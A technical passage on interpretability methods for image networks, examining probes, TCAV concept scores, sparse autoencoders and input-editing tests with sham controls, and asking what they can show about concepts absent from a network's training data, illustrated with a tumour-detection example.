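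The table also has to cover any data used for pretraining. Many networks start from weights that someone else trained on a larger collection, and those weights already respond to features that varied there. For example, a feature can be constant in a hospital's scans but vary in the photographs used for pretraining, in which case it was constant only during the last stage of training.

Pretraining data are often secret. Merullo and colleagues tried to estimate how often a term had occurred in the data from how linear its relation was in the model. They trained a regression on OLMo and applied it to GPT-J. For 65% of terms, the prediction was within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 42% when the regression used only the model's confidence and accuracy. Predictions of how often two terms had occurred together were barely better than guessing the average.

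Individual estimates could be far off. Princess Diana appears about 27,000 times in GPT-J's training text, but the method estimated 5,826 when the relation started from Prince William and 131 when it started from Prince Harry. The method can roughly indicate whether a term was common, but it cannot show that a cell of the table was empty.

### Probing for a property that never varied

The data table shows what a network could have learned. A probe tests whether the network's activations carry a feature. It learns to predict the feature from the activations of one layer, while the network's weights stay fixed. A concept activation vector comes from a linear probe. If the probe predicts the feature well on new examples, the feature is readable from that layer. Many researchers have taken this as a sign that the network relies on the feature.

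In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this assumption by holding a property constant throughout training. Their networks had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They took a large public collection of sentence pairs and kept those in which both main verbs were in the past tense, which left 69,652 pairs for training. Tense could not help with the task, because it was the same in every example. They made two more sets the same way, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects. For comparison, they trained networks on equally large samples in which the property varied.

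They then trained probes to tell past from present tense, or singular from plural. Guessing would score 50%. To keep the probes from memorising words, they used different target verbs or nouns in the probes' training and test sentences. The table gives the range of probe accuracy over four network designs. In the first two columns of results, the networks started with pretrained *word vectors*, lists of numbers that represent words, learned from other text. In the last two, the word vectors started with random values.

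| Property | Pretrained, property varied | Pretrained, property constant | Random, property varied | Random, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 80–83% | 78–83% | 61–64% | 61–63% |
| Subject number | 77–82% | 76–80% | 67–70% | 67–71% |
| Object number | 73–76% | 72–75% | 64–65% | 62–64% |

The probes identified tense with about 80% accuracy in networks trained on task data where tense was constant and therefore useless, nearly as accurately as in networks trained on data where it varied. Replacing the pretrained word vectors with random ones lowered accuracy to a little over 60%. Most of what the probes detected had therefore come from the pretrained vectors, which had been trained on text containing verbs in every tense.

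Accuracy with random word vectors was still above 50%, by the same amount in both conditions. Imperfect filtering might explain part of this excess. Ravichander and colleagues used a parser to assign tenses, and its labels agreed with the probe's labels only 89% of the time, so some of the supposedly past-tense sentences were probably in the present. Other verbs in a sentence could also vary in tense. However, a second experiment showed that even without such filtering problems, networks can carry information that doesn't help with their task.

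In that experiment, the inputs were strings of the letters a and b, and the task was to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a c at a random place after the first letter in half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller networks did the task equally well and carried less information about the c, so spare capacity seems to let networks keep irrelevant information. Unlike tense, the c varied in training, so this result concerns irrelevant features rather than constant ones.

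So a probe may be able to read a feature even if the network did not learn it from its task and does not use it. Ravichander and colleagues consider a probe's failure to find a feature more informative than its success. But a probe can fail because it is too simple or has too few examples, so one failed probe does not prove that the information is absent.

The lung-nodule network predicts eight properties, several of them moderately well, but its malignancy score hardly depends on those predictions. The predictions feed into the score through their own pathway, while a second pathway carries the network's other activations. Ali and colleagues replaced the predicted properties with zeros, with averages, with those of other patients, and with the radiologists' own ratings. None of these replacements changed any classification. The network may still have used the same properties through the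 second pathway, which the experiment did not alter.

### Control networks

A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline, and 50% is usually too low. The simplest control is an untrained network with the same design and random weights. Random layers retain information about their input, so a probe can often decode some of it.

*Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports that some individual units in untrained networks respond more to faces than to other objects. When the researchers trained the networks on 500 ImageNet classes without recognisable faces, the units' preference for faces became significantly weaker. Training without a concept can therefore reduce a network's selectivity for it, so an untrained network does not always give the lowest baseline.

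The other control is a network trained on the same data without the concept. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, removed every image with a face from the training set of AlexNet, an early image network, and trained it from scratch. The network showed no significant deficit in categorising faces or telling them apart. A group of face-selective units still formed, though it was less specific to faces than in a normally trained network. The network had therefore learned much of what it needed from other images.

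The two controls divide a probe's accuracy into parts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe for small tumours scores 85% on the network under study, 81% on one trained without small tumours, and 70% on an untrained one. The small tumours in training would then account for 4 of the 85 points. Another 11 would come from learning about other things, such as edges and tissue, and the probe would reach the remaining 70 without any training of the network. Each score should be averaged over several random starts, since a difference of 4 points could easily be luck.

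If the network under study began with pretrained weights, there should be two untrained controls, one with random weights and one with the pretrained weights before any training on the task. In the experiments on tense, random word vectors made it possible to distinguish information supplied by pretraining from information learned on the task. A control with the usual pretraining, trained on task data without the concept, would not have separated the two, because pretraining had supplied most of the information.

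### Continuous concepts

Tumour size is a measurement, and dividing it into "small" and "large" discards information. In *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018) replaced the classifier with a linear regression that predicts the measurement from the activations. They used a network built to detect breast cancer in tissue images, and the concepts included the area, shape and texture of cell nuclei.

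They judged whether a layer carried a concept by the regression's R²,

R² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²,

where c is the measured value for an image, ĉ the predicted value, and c̄ the average over all images. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average. Most concepts were already readable in early layers. One exception was the Euler coefficient, a measure of shape, for which R² was close to zero on average and varied greatly between runs. Graziani and colleagues concluded that the direction the regression found for it might be random. The regression always returns some direction, so R² is needed to decide whether that direction deserves any further attention.

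R² has to be computed on images that weren't used to fit the regression, because a regression with more inputs than examples can usually fit any set of numbers exactly, even random ones. A layer can have thousands of activations, and Graziani and colleagues had 300 images for their concepts.

R² also depends on how much the concept varies among the images. Suppose a probe predicts tumour size from a network's activations with a typical error of 5 millimetres. If sizes have a standard deviation of 10 millimetres, R² is 1 − 25/100 = 0.75. If most tumours in the collection are large and the standard deviation is only 6 millimetres, R² falls to 1 − 25/36 = 0.31, although the network represents size just as well. If all the tumours are the same size, the formula divides by zero. The images used for probing should therefore cover the full range of sizes even when the training data did not, and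 the error in millimetres is worth reporting alongside R².

### Sparse autoencoders and an unseen class

Some tools for examining activations must themselves be trained, and their training data can also have gaps. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites the activations of the first as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Researchers hope that each number, or neuron, in the list will stand for one recognisable concept. If no neuron corresponds to a concept, the original network may still represent it, because the autoencoder's training data may have contained too few examples of the concept.

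In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an autoencoder's training data lacks a concept. They collected the activations of DINOv3, a pretrained image network, for photographs from ten classes. They trained some autoencoders on the activations for all ten classes and others on nine, leaving out the tench, a kind of fish. Then they looked for neurons, or combinations of neurons, that were active for tench and for little else.

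They tried a Top-K autoencoder, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest neurons for each input, and a ReLU autoencoder, which keeps every neuron with a positive value. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of selected images that are tench (precision) with the share of tench images that the neurons select (recall).

| Autoencoder | F1, trained with tench | F1, trained without tench |
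|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| ReLU | 0.87 | 0.74 |

In the Top-K autoencoder trained on all ten classes, a single neuron reached 0.98. When tench was left out of training, Zhang and colleagues could still pick out many tench images by combining neurons that had formed for other classes. In the ReLU version, 94% of the images selected this way were tench, but the selection included only 61% of the tench images. The results for the other nine classes hardly changed.

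Zhang and colleagues left tench out of the autoencoder's training but not out of DINOv3's, so the experiment does not show that an image network can represent a class it has never seen. Tench was the easiest of the ten classes to separate with a straight boundary in DINOv3's activations. The drop from 0.98 to 0.80 came from the autoencoder, since DINOv3 stayed the same. Choosing the neurons also required labelled photographs of tench, so someone who did not already suspect the concept was there might not have found the combination.

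A missing neuron is thus weak evidence that a network lacks a concept, and a linear probe on the original activations is a useful second check. Nor does finding neurons that detect a concept show that the concept was in the training data. A combination of neurons reached an F1 of 0.80 for tench, although the autoencoder had trained only on the other nine classes.

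## Concept activation vectors applied to a concept the network never saw

A probe can show that a network's activations carry a concept, but not that the concept affects the output. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* proposed *testing with concept activation vectors* (TCAV) to measure this effect. TCAV measures whether a small move along the direction found by a linear probe raises the logit for a class. TCAV also returns a score for a concept that was missing from the training data.

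### Computing a TCAV score

Suppose a network learned to detect tumours from scans in which every tumour was medium or large, and someone wants a score for the concept "small tumour". The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect examples of the concept, here scans with small tumours from another hospital, and a set of random images as counterexamples. About 30 examples of a concept were enough in one of the paper's experiments.
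2. Choose a layer of the trained network and record its activations a(x) for every image in both sets.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The CAV, v, is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept examples and scaled to length 1.
4. For each input x of the class in question, compute the directional derivative S(x), the rate at which the logit rises as the activations move along v.
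5. Divide the number of inputs with a positive derivative by the number of inputs in the class.

If h is the part of the network that turns the layer's activations into the logit for the class, the derivative is

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(a(x) + εv) − h(a(x))] / ε = ∇h(a(x)) · v,

and the score is

TCAV = (number of class inputs with S(x) > 0) / (number of class inputs).

If the derivative is positive for 80 of 100 tumour scans, the score is 0.8. A score near 0.5 means the concept raises the logit about as often as it lowers it. The size of the derivative has no effect on the score.

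The derivative describes the effect of a very small step away from inputs that already belong to the class, here scans with medium and large tumours. A high score for "small tumour" would mean that making the activations of these scans slightly more like those of small tumours raises the logit. The score would not give the network's output for a scan that contains a small tumour.

Replacing the random images with examples of a second concept gives a *relative* CAV. For tumour size, a direction that separates small tumours from large ones would be more useful than one that separates small tumours from random scans, because the second direction could represent tumour tissue rather than size.

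### The significance test

Any two sets of images produce a CAV, even two random ones. To filter out meaningless directions, *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* repeats the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random images each time. A two-sided t-test then compares the mean score m with 0.5:

t = (m − 0.5) / (s/√n),

where s is the standard deviation of the scores and n the number of runs. The paper halves the usual threshold for significance to allow for multiple tests. In one layer of an image network, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras, and the test correctly removed it.

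With 500 runs, even a weak tendency passes the test. If every run scores either 0 or 1, a mean of about 0.55 is enough at a threshold of 0.025. Only the random images change between runs, while the concept examples and the network stay the same. The test therefore measures how much the result depends on the choice of random images, and it cannot detect a poor set of concept examples or an effect of the network's starting weights.

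### Two statements about what the network must have learned

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* describes TCAV as "not limited to concepts considered during training". In slides for a talk on the paper, its first author, Been Kim, likewise states that the method works "even if the concept was not part of the training". But she also states there that TCAV measures a concept's importance "if and only if your network learned about it", which, taken literally, conflicts with the other two statements.

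They are compatible if "part of the training" refers to labels. According to one of the slides, the method works even if nobody tagged the training data with the concept. The paper's examples fit this reading. The image networks had no labels for stripes, but stripes varied across the photographs and helped to identify zebras, so they could shape the weights. The concept "female" also had a high score for the class "apron", although the networks had no labels for gender. A concept must therefore have influenced the weights, even if it was never a label.

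Kim's condition is about what a score means, as is the weak reading of the claim by Hassanpour and colleagues. No step of the procedure checks whether Kim's condition holds.

### A significant score for an unlearned concept

A small example shows why the significance test does not fill this gap. In it, a layer has three activations, and the logit is their weighted sum plus a bias. The first two activations vary across the training images. The third is zero for all of them and becomes active only when the unseen concept is present. After training, the weights are (3, −1, 0.1). The data determined the first two weights, and the third is left over from the random initialization.

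The concept examples strongly activate the third unit, and the random images do not. The classifier therefore separates them easily and finds nearly the same CAV with every batch of random images, say (0.05, 0.02, 0.998). The derivative is

3 × 0.05 − 1 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.998 ≈ 0.23.

The gradient of a linear readout is the same for every input, so every input has this derivative and the score is 1. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) prove the general result in *E-TCAV*: when only a linear step separates the layer from the logit, the score depends only on the sign of the product of the weights and the CAV, so it must be 0 or 1. The last layer before the output usually meets this condition in common image networks such as ResNet and DenseNet.

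The CAV is almost at right angles to the gradient, even though a score of 1 looks like the strongest possible influence. A step of length 1 along the CAV raises the logit by 0.23, compared with 3.16 for a step of the same length along the gradient. The gradient has length 3.16, so the cosine between the two is 0.23/3.16 = 0.07, an angle of about 86 degrees.

All 500 runs would give a score of 1, and the concept would pass the test easily. The CAV would have to turn by at least four degrees for the score to change. An unlearned concept can fail if its CAV varies that much between batches, but the variation would cause the failure, and a learned concept with an equally unstable CAV could fail too.

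If the third weight had started at −0.2, the derivative would be 0.15 − 0.02 − 0.20 = −0.07, and the score would be 0 in all 500 runs. The two networks give the same output for every training image, yet their scores are opposite and both are highly significant. To detect this, one would have to retrain the network as well as choose new random images.

The score of an unseen concept is sometimes less arbitrary. In the example, the trained weights contribute 0.13 of the derivative of 0.23, so the score is 1 for any starting weight above −0.13. If the concept had more in common with the training images, its CAV might be (0.60, 0.20, 0.77). The derivative would be 1.68, and only a starting weight below about −2 could make it negative. A small tumour with the same texture and edges as the large ones could be such a case.

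In the earlier logistic model with 90% positive examples, a feature that is always present acts as a second bias with a positive weight. The derivative along it is therefore positive in every network retrained from small starting weights, so in this case the score of 1 reflects a learned influence.

### The caption experiment

The main evidence that TCAV scores can be correct comes from an experiment in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* that controlled what the networks could learn. The training images of zebras, cabs and cucumbers each had a word written at the bottom. In one version of the data, the word always matched the image. In the others, a random word replaced it in a set share of the images, up to 100%. The researchers trained four networks, one on each version of the data.

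The researchers tested each network on images without captions to find out what it relied on. High accuracy meant that the network used the picture, and a drop suggested that it used the caption. They then computed TCAV scores for two concepts, image and caption. The image examples were pictures of the class, and the caption examples were captioned images with the pixels outside the caption shuffled.

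For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, even when the caption was always right, and the image concept had the higher score. For cucumbers, some networks relied on the caption and others on the picture. As the captions became less reliable, accuracy without captions and the score for the image concept both rose. TCAV scores closely followed the networks' behaviour in both classes.

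The experiment also tested *saliency maps*, which highlight the pixels with the most effect on the output. Fifty people looked at maps for the networks with the most and the least reliable captions and rated how important the picture and the caption were. They correctly identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

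Every network was trained only on captioned images, so part of any drop in accuracy could come from the missing caption itself rather than the loss of the word. Since this was true of all the networks, it would not explain why the result for cucumbers changed with the captions' reliability. Only one network was trained at each level of reliability, and another random start might have produced a network that relied differently on picture and caption. Most importantly, pictures and captions both varied in the training data. The experiment therefore supports TCAV for concepts the network had a chance to learn, but it did not test a concept absent from the training data.

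### The choice of concept examples

Even for familiar concepts, the CAV depends heavily on the images that define it. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues used a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. They computed two CAVs for each of 32 concepts, one from each of two public image collections. The CAVs identified their concepts well in both collections, with average AUCs of 0.92 and 0.88. But the two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08, so they were nearly at right angles. The similarity was 0.27 for "ceiling" and slightly negative for "rock".

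One likely reason is that the collections differ in content. Dogs appear in 12% of the images in one and 0.5% in the other. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend concept examples that resemble the network's training data. This is sensible for concepts that occur in that data, but it can't be done fully for a concept that doesn't. If the training data has no scans with small tumours, they have to come from elsewhere, such as another hospital, and the CAV may then represent that hospital's scanner as well as tumour size.

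They also questioned whether networks could use the concepts the way explanations suggest. If a network recognises a bathroom by its toilet and shower, those objects should be at least as easy to learn as the room. They trained linear classifiers on the activations of a standard image network and measured average precision, adjusted for how common each concept or class was. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes those concepts are often used to explain. For bird photographs, the median was 2.3% for features of the birds and 65.9% for the species.

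Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation should use only concepts that are easy to learn, and that even this doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. The comparison is indirect because they estimated how easy the concepts were to learn from a network trained on other photographs. They report no significant difference with a network trained on scenes.

The choice of counterexamples also affects CAVs. In *Explaining Explainability* (2024), Nicolson, Schut and colleagues trained a network to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, and computed CAVs for medical concepts such as irregular streaks. With random images as counterexamples, the classifiers behind the CAVs were only 50–65% accurate. With images that doctors had labelled as lacking the concept, accuracy rose to 60–75%, but concepts with opposite meanings now often had the most similar CAVs. This may be because the opposites shared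 counterexamples.

Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could produce meaningful scores, although the scores looked convincing. Many were consistent across layers, and irregular features had high scores for the malignant class, as a doctor would expect. Agreement with medical knowledge is therefore weak evidence that a CAV represents the concept it is named after.

### Concepts that occur together

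If two concepts usually occur together in training, their CAVs can become hard to separate, which Nicolson and colleagues call *entanglement*. They generated images of simple objects with different colours, shapes and textures, and trained networks on versions of the data that differed in how strongly red was associated with triangles. When all combinations were equally common, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity. When only triangles could be red, the similarity was slightly positive. When every triangle was also red, the two CAVs were almost the same.

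Colour was irrelevant to one class in these data, "striped triangle". In the network trained on all combinations, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores for this class across several layers. In the network trained on data where only triangles were red, "red" also had a high score. That network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues consider it unlikely that it used colour. Perfect accuracy shows that red was not necessary for recognising the class, but red could still have raised the logit a little. A test that changed only an object's colour would show whether it did.

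If a feature is constant within a class, the network may represent it along a similar direction to the class's other features. For example, if every tumour in training is large, a high score for "large tumour" could reflect only the network's response to tumour tissue.

A score can mislead even when the network must have learned the concept. In the same set of experiments, classifiers for shapes were over 93% accurate in every layer, but "cross" had a positive influence on a class in one layer and a negative influence in the next. To measure such conflicts, Nicolson and colleagues used

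consistency = |2(q − 0.5)|,

where q is the share of layers in which the concept's score is higher than that of random CAVs. It is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they are evenly split. The average was 0.84 for the generated images and 0.87 for a network trained on ImageNet. However, 23% and 14% of the values were 0.5 or lower, which means that at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. Someone who computes a score for only one layer would not notice.

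### CAVs built without the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested more directly whether a CAV represents the concept it is named after. For each of 148 concepts, such as "horse", they trained a classifier on the activations of ResNet-50, using 50 images with the concept and 50 without. They searched other images without horses for 50 that the classifier wrongly labelled "horse". They then trained a second classifier to separate these false positives from ordinary images without horses, so its training set contained no horses.

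On new images, half of which contained the concept, the ordinary classifiers averaged 81% accuracy and the classifiers trained without the concept averaged 74%. The two CAVs for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", two concepts that often share a room. Much of an ordinary CAV therefore seems to represent things that accompany the concept, such as grass around a horse.

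Images that strongly match a CAV can reveal some of these co-occurring features. The CAV for "car" responded to roads and vegetation, and the one for "building" often responded to the top corners of the image, where the sky would be. The classifiers' accuracy did not reveal either problem.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues expect an unlearned concept to be easier to detect, because the classifier should then have poor accuracy. This is true if the activations contain no linear trace of the concept, but in the example with three activations, the third unit separates the concept examples almost perfectly, even though the training data had no effect on the weight that connects it to the output. Poor accuracy is a good reason to discard a CAV, but as with the probes for constant verb tense, good accuracy does not show that the network learned to use the concept.

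### Pattern-based CAVs

Several recent papers propose repairs for noisy or inaccurate directions. A classifier's aim is to separate two groups, and the direction that does this best can differ from the one in which the concept changes the activations. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, propose *pattern-based* CAVs, which estimate the change itself. With a label t for whether each image contains the concept, the direction is

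v = Σ (a(x) − ā)(t − t̄) / (n σₜ²),

where ā and t̄ are averages, n is the number of images and σₜ² is the variance of t. For a concept that is either present or absent, v points from the average activations without the concept to the average activations with it.

One of their toy examples has a readout with weights (1, −1) and a concept that raises both activations equally, along (1, 1). The effects cancel, so the concept has no influence on the logit. If the first activation is twice as variable as the second for unrelated reasons, a typical linear classifier gives it less weight, and the classifier's direction might be (0.5, 1) before scaling. The derivative is then proportional to 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the score is 0. If the second activation is the noisier one, the direction is (1, 0.5) and the score is 1. Using the difference between the averages as the direction gives (1, 1) in both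 cases, and the derivative is correctly zero. In practice, sampling error would put the derivative slightly above or below zero, and the mean score over many runs would be near 0.5.

Pahde and colleagues then tested three networks on images of artificial birds in ten classes. Each class had one defining part, such as the beak or the wings, and the other parts were random, so an accurate network had to use the defining part. On two of the networks, pattern-based CAVs gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible, while classifier-based CAVs did not fully show the network's dependence on that part. On the third, all the methods did equally well.

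Better directions can also help remove a spurious cue. Pahde and colleagues added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images in a set of skin photographs, and to no images of other classes. VGG16's accuracy was 0.82 on clean test images but 0.28 when every test image had a timestamp. They then trained the network further with a penalty on its sensitivity to the timestamp's direction. Accuracy on the stamped images rose to 0.69 with a pattern-based CAV and to 0.36 with one from a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier. Accuracy on clean images fell by no more than 0.02. The gain was much smaller for a transformer network, from 0.67 to 0.73.

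Pattern-based CAVs are not always better than classifier-based ones. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that the two were very similar in their network and usually matched the same kinds of images. A difference between averages also includes anything that usually accompanies the concept, such as the grass around the horse. In their experiments, two other changes generally brought the CAVs closer to the intended concepts. One fits the CAV to outlines of the concept in each image, and the other makes the CAV ignore where in the image a feature occurs.

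### Reducing the variation between runs

Aslam and colleagues tested whether the same averaging method makes TCAV scores more stable. One of their networks learned to classify photographs of faces by hair colour, and the concept was "necktie". In the source collection, 99.35% of the people with blonde hair wear no necktie. The researchers expected neckties to raise the logit for "not blonde". The table gives the mean score and standard deviation over 30 runs for the last layers of a DenseNet, in order.

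| Layer | Support vector machine | Difference of averages |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.94 ± 0.15 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| 14 | 0.99 ± 0.05 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| 15 | 0.52 ± 0.40 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| 16 | 0.45 ± 0.34 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Average pooling | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |

With the support vector machine, the results for layers 15 and 16 were not significant. Using the difference of averages removed the variation and the conflict between layers. But the expected answer was based on the make-up of the data, not on a test of the network's behaviour. The agreement between layers makes that answer more plausible, though testing the network on photographs with neckties altered or removed would be a stronger test.

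Layer 16 also shows a danger of using many runs. More runs make the estimate of the mean more precise but don't improve the CAV. With 30 runs, a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.34 are compatible with 0.5. If 500 runs had the same mean and standard deviation, t would be about −3.2, and the negative influence would be statistically significant.

The improvement also varies with the data. The average standard deviation fell from 0.27 to 0.11 for a ResNet-50 trained on skin lesions, but it did not fall for one trained on artificial shapes. On ImageNet, scores from the support vector machine generally agreed better between layers, and Aslam and colleagues recommend that classifier for such data.

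Another approach is to use more random images. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) prove in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that, under some technical conditions, the variance of a CAV from logistic regression falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. The variance of each directional derivative falls at the same rate. The variance of the TCAV score need not fall, because some inputs may have derivatives so close to zero that a tiny change in the CAV reverses their sign.

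Averaging over runs reduces the variance of the score roughly in inverse proportion to their number. In experiments with images, income records and film reviews, the variance of the CAVs fell as predicted, but the variance of the scores soon levelled off. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend many runs with a moderate number of random images for a stable score, and more images per run for a stable CAV. Neither choice shows whether the network learned the concept, because the CAV of an unlearned concept also settles on a fixed direction as N grows.

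### Repairs for an unseen concept

All the repairs above improve the estimate of the concept's direction, which helps when the problem is noise or correlated features. In the example with three activations, the direction was already accurate. If the CAV (0.05, 0.02, 0.998) is exactly the difference between the averages, the pattern-based method would return the same derivative of 0.23 and the same score of 1. The method could even help an unlearned concept pass the significance test by reducing the variation between runs. Outlines of the concept would not help either, because the fault is in a weight after the layer, not in the CAV.

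Researchers have also developed measures of *faithfulness*, or how well an explanation represents the network's computation. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) argue that checking this requires a surrogate, a simpler model that computes the output from the concepts. If the surrogate's output differs from the network's, the explanation has left something out or misstated it. They study methods that discover concepts automatically, but one could test a set of CAVs the same way.

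A faithfulness test, like ordinary test accuracy, can reveal a wrong coefficient for a concept only on images in which that concept varies. If no test image contains a small tumour, the surrogate's value for that concept hardly changes, and almost any coefficient for it fits equally well once the intercept is adjusted. Even on images in which the concept varies, the test would show only whether the explanation matches this particular network, including any weights left over from its random start.

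Two checks address the unseen concept. The simpler one compares the CAV with the directions in which the training images moved the layer's activations. In the example, these are the first two directions, which account for 0.05² + 0.02² = 0.0029, or about 0.3%, of the CAV's squared length. With a share this small, the score may depend on weights the data never affected. In a real layer, most directions vary at least a little, so the analyst has to choose a cut-off.

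The other check is to retrain the network on the same data from several random starts and compute a new CAV for each network. Suppose the third weight starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and training always sets the other two to 3 and −1. The score would be 1 in about three quarters of the networks and 0 in the rest, which suggests a fairly strong but inconsistent influence. The derivatives are more informative because their average would approach 0.13, the contribution of the trained weights. With ten networks, the standard error would be about 0.06. Real networks can also differ in the scale of their activations, so the derivatives may have to be divided by the length of each network's gradient before comparison.

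## Changing the feature in the input and measuring the response

An insertion test changes the image itself, by as much as the researcher chooses, whereas a TCAV score describes the effect of a very small step in a layer's activations. The test needs no concept activation vector, so an unlucky choice of concept examples cannot affect its result, but the quality of the edit can.

### The causal concept effect

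A formal version of the test comes from Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*. Been Kim, the first author of the TCAV paper, was one of them. Let f(I) be the network's output for an image I, and let C be a concept that is either present (1) or absent (0). The *causal concept effect* is

CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)].

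E is an average over images, and do(C = 1) means making the concept present and leaving everything else unchanged. With matched pairs of images, the effect is the average difference in output between the two images in a pair. For a feature with many values, such as size, the researcher compares two chosen values.

In Goyal and colleagues' simplest example, each image contains one bar, and the network has to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In one version of the data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. Goyal and colleagues switched the colour of every test bar and kept its position and width. With enough training data, the network gave the same answer for both colours, so the effect of colour was zero. But the TCAV score for colour was 1.0, probably because colour and orientation were strongly correlated.

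The definition assumes that one concept can change while the others stay the same. This is only partly possible for tumour size, because a larger tumour also has a longer edge and hides more healthy tissue. The measured effect also depends on how the researcher edits the scan. Pasting in a fixed picture can give a different result from redrawing the whole scan, even for the same concept.

Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. If a pasted metal clip raises the logit by 2 in half the scans and lowers it by 2 in the other half, the causal concept effect is zero, although the network responds to every clip. The spread of the differences is therefore worth reporting along with the average.

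### The procedure

For tumour size, a full test has six steps:

1. Choose images that lack the feature, here healthy scans.
2. Make several copies of each with the feature at different values, such as the same tumour at 5, 10, 20 and 40 millimetres in the same place.
3. For each copy, make a *sham edit*, which goes through the same editing steps but does not add the feature.
4. Inspect the edits and discard the failed ones before looking at any outputs.
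5. Run all the images through the network, subtract the logit for the sham edit from the logit for the real one, and average the differences at each size.
6. Plot these averages against size, with error bars, and mark the range of sizes that occurred in training.

The plot is the *response curve*. In this invented example, the network's average logit for unaltered healthy scans is −3.0:

| Pasted patch | Logit with tumour | Logit with healthy tissue (sham) | Difference |
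|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | −2.6 | −2.8 | 0.2 |
| 10 mm | −1.4 | −2.4 | 1.0 |
| 20 mm | 1.0 | −1.6 | 2.6 |
| 40 mm | 3.2 | −0.4 | 3.6 |

Without the sham edits, the largest tumour would seem to raise the logit by 6.2, but pasting alone accounts for 2.6 of that. Subtracting this leaves 3.6 for the tumour itself, assuming that the two effects add up, which they may not in a nonlinear network. If the network responds to a pasted edge only when there is tumour tissue inside it, a sham edit with healthy tissue will not reveal this.

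Different artefacts need different sham edits. The tumours that Hassanpour and colleagues pasted could have affected the network through their edges, through traces of the scans they came from, or through texture lost in shrinking. Pasting in a patch of healthy tissue tests for the effect of the edges. If the patch comes from the same scan as the tumour, it also tests for traces of the source. Shrinking a tumour, enlarging it back to its original size, and comparing it with the untouched version tests for the effect of lost texture.

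### Sham edits in recent studies

Several studies from 2026 use such controls. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) examines how image classifiers respond when a visual cue is removed. For comparison, the study includes a sham edit, which uses the same software on the same region but preserves the cue. It also alters five random regions of the same size for each cue, and a region just outside the cue. Neither the sham edits nor the edits to random regions reproduced the effect of removing the cue, but editing the neighbouring region had an intermediate effect. The response to an edit near the cue can therefore be partly a response to changes in the cue's surroundings.

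In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) study models that answer questions about images. To measure how much a model relies on the surrounding scene, they erase an object, leave the things that usually accompany it, and ask whether the object is there. The control question is about an unrelated absent object in the same edited image. Reliance is the difference between the two error rates:

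R = P(wrong answer about the erased object) − P(wrong answer about the unrelated object).

Both questions are about the same image, so a general loss of image quality affects the answers to both. Traces of the erased object could still affect the answer to the first question alone. In a further check on two models, placebo edits changed the answers about a tenth as much as erasing the object did.

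Mohammad and Younis also compared how strongly models relied on words pasted into an image with how often photographs of real handwritten stickers misled the same models. Across nine models that they had not used to design their measure of reliance, the rank correlation was 0.93. A model's response to an artificial edit can thus predict its response to real photographs, at least when the edit is as simple as adding a word.

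### Checking the edits

Some edits fail to make the intended change. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) tested a seal detector by replacing each seal with plausible ice. The detector then found nothing in 36 of 44 images. In the same study, 24 of the edits meant to replace a seal with a boat removed the seal without adding a boat. Someone who analysed those images without looking at them would have reported the effect of removing a seal as the effect of adding a boat.

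Other edits change more than the intended feature. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) used generated edits to find out which features affected a classifier of hair colour. Five proposed features passed the statistical test, but only two survived an inspection of the images. "Feature a man" had passed with a p-value of 0.003, but 11 of the 33 edits meant to make this change had also altered the hair colour or turned the person into someone else.

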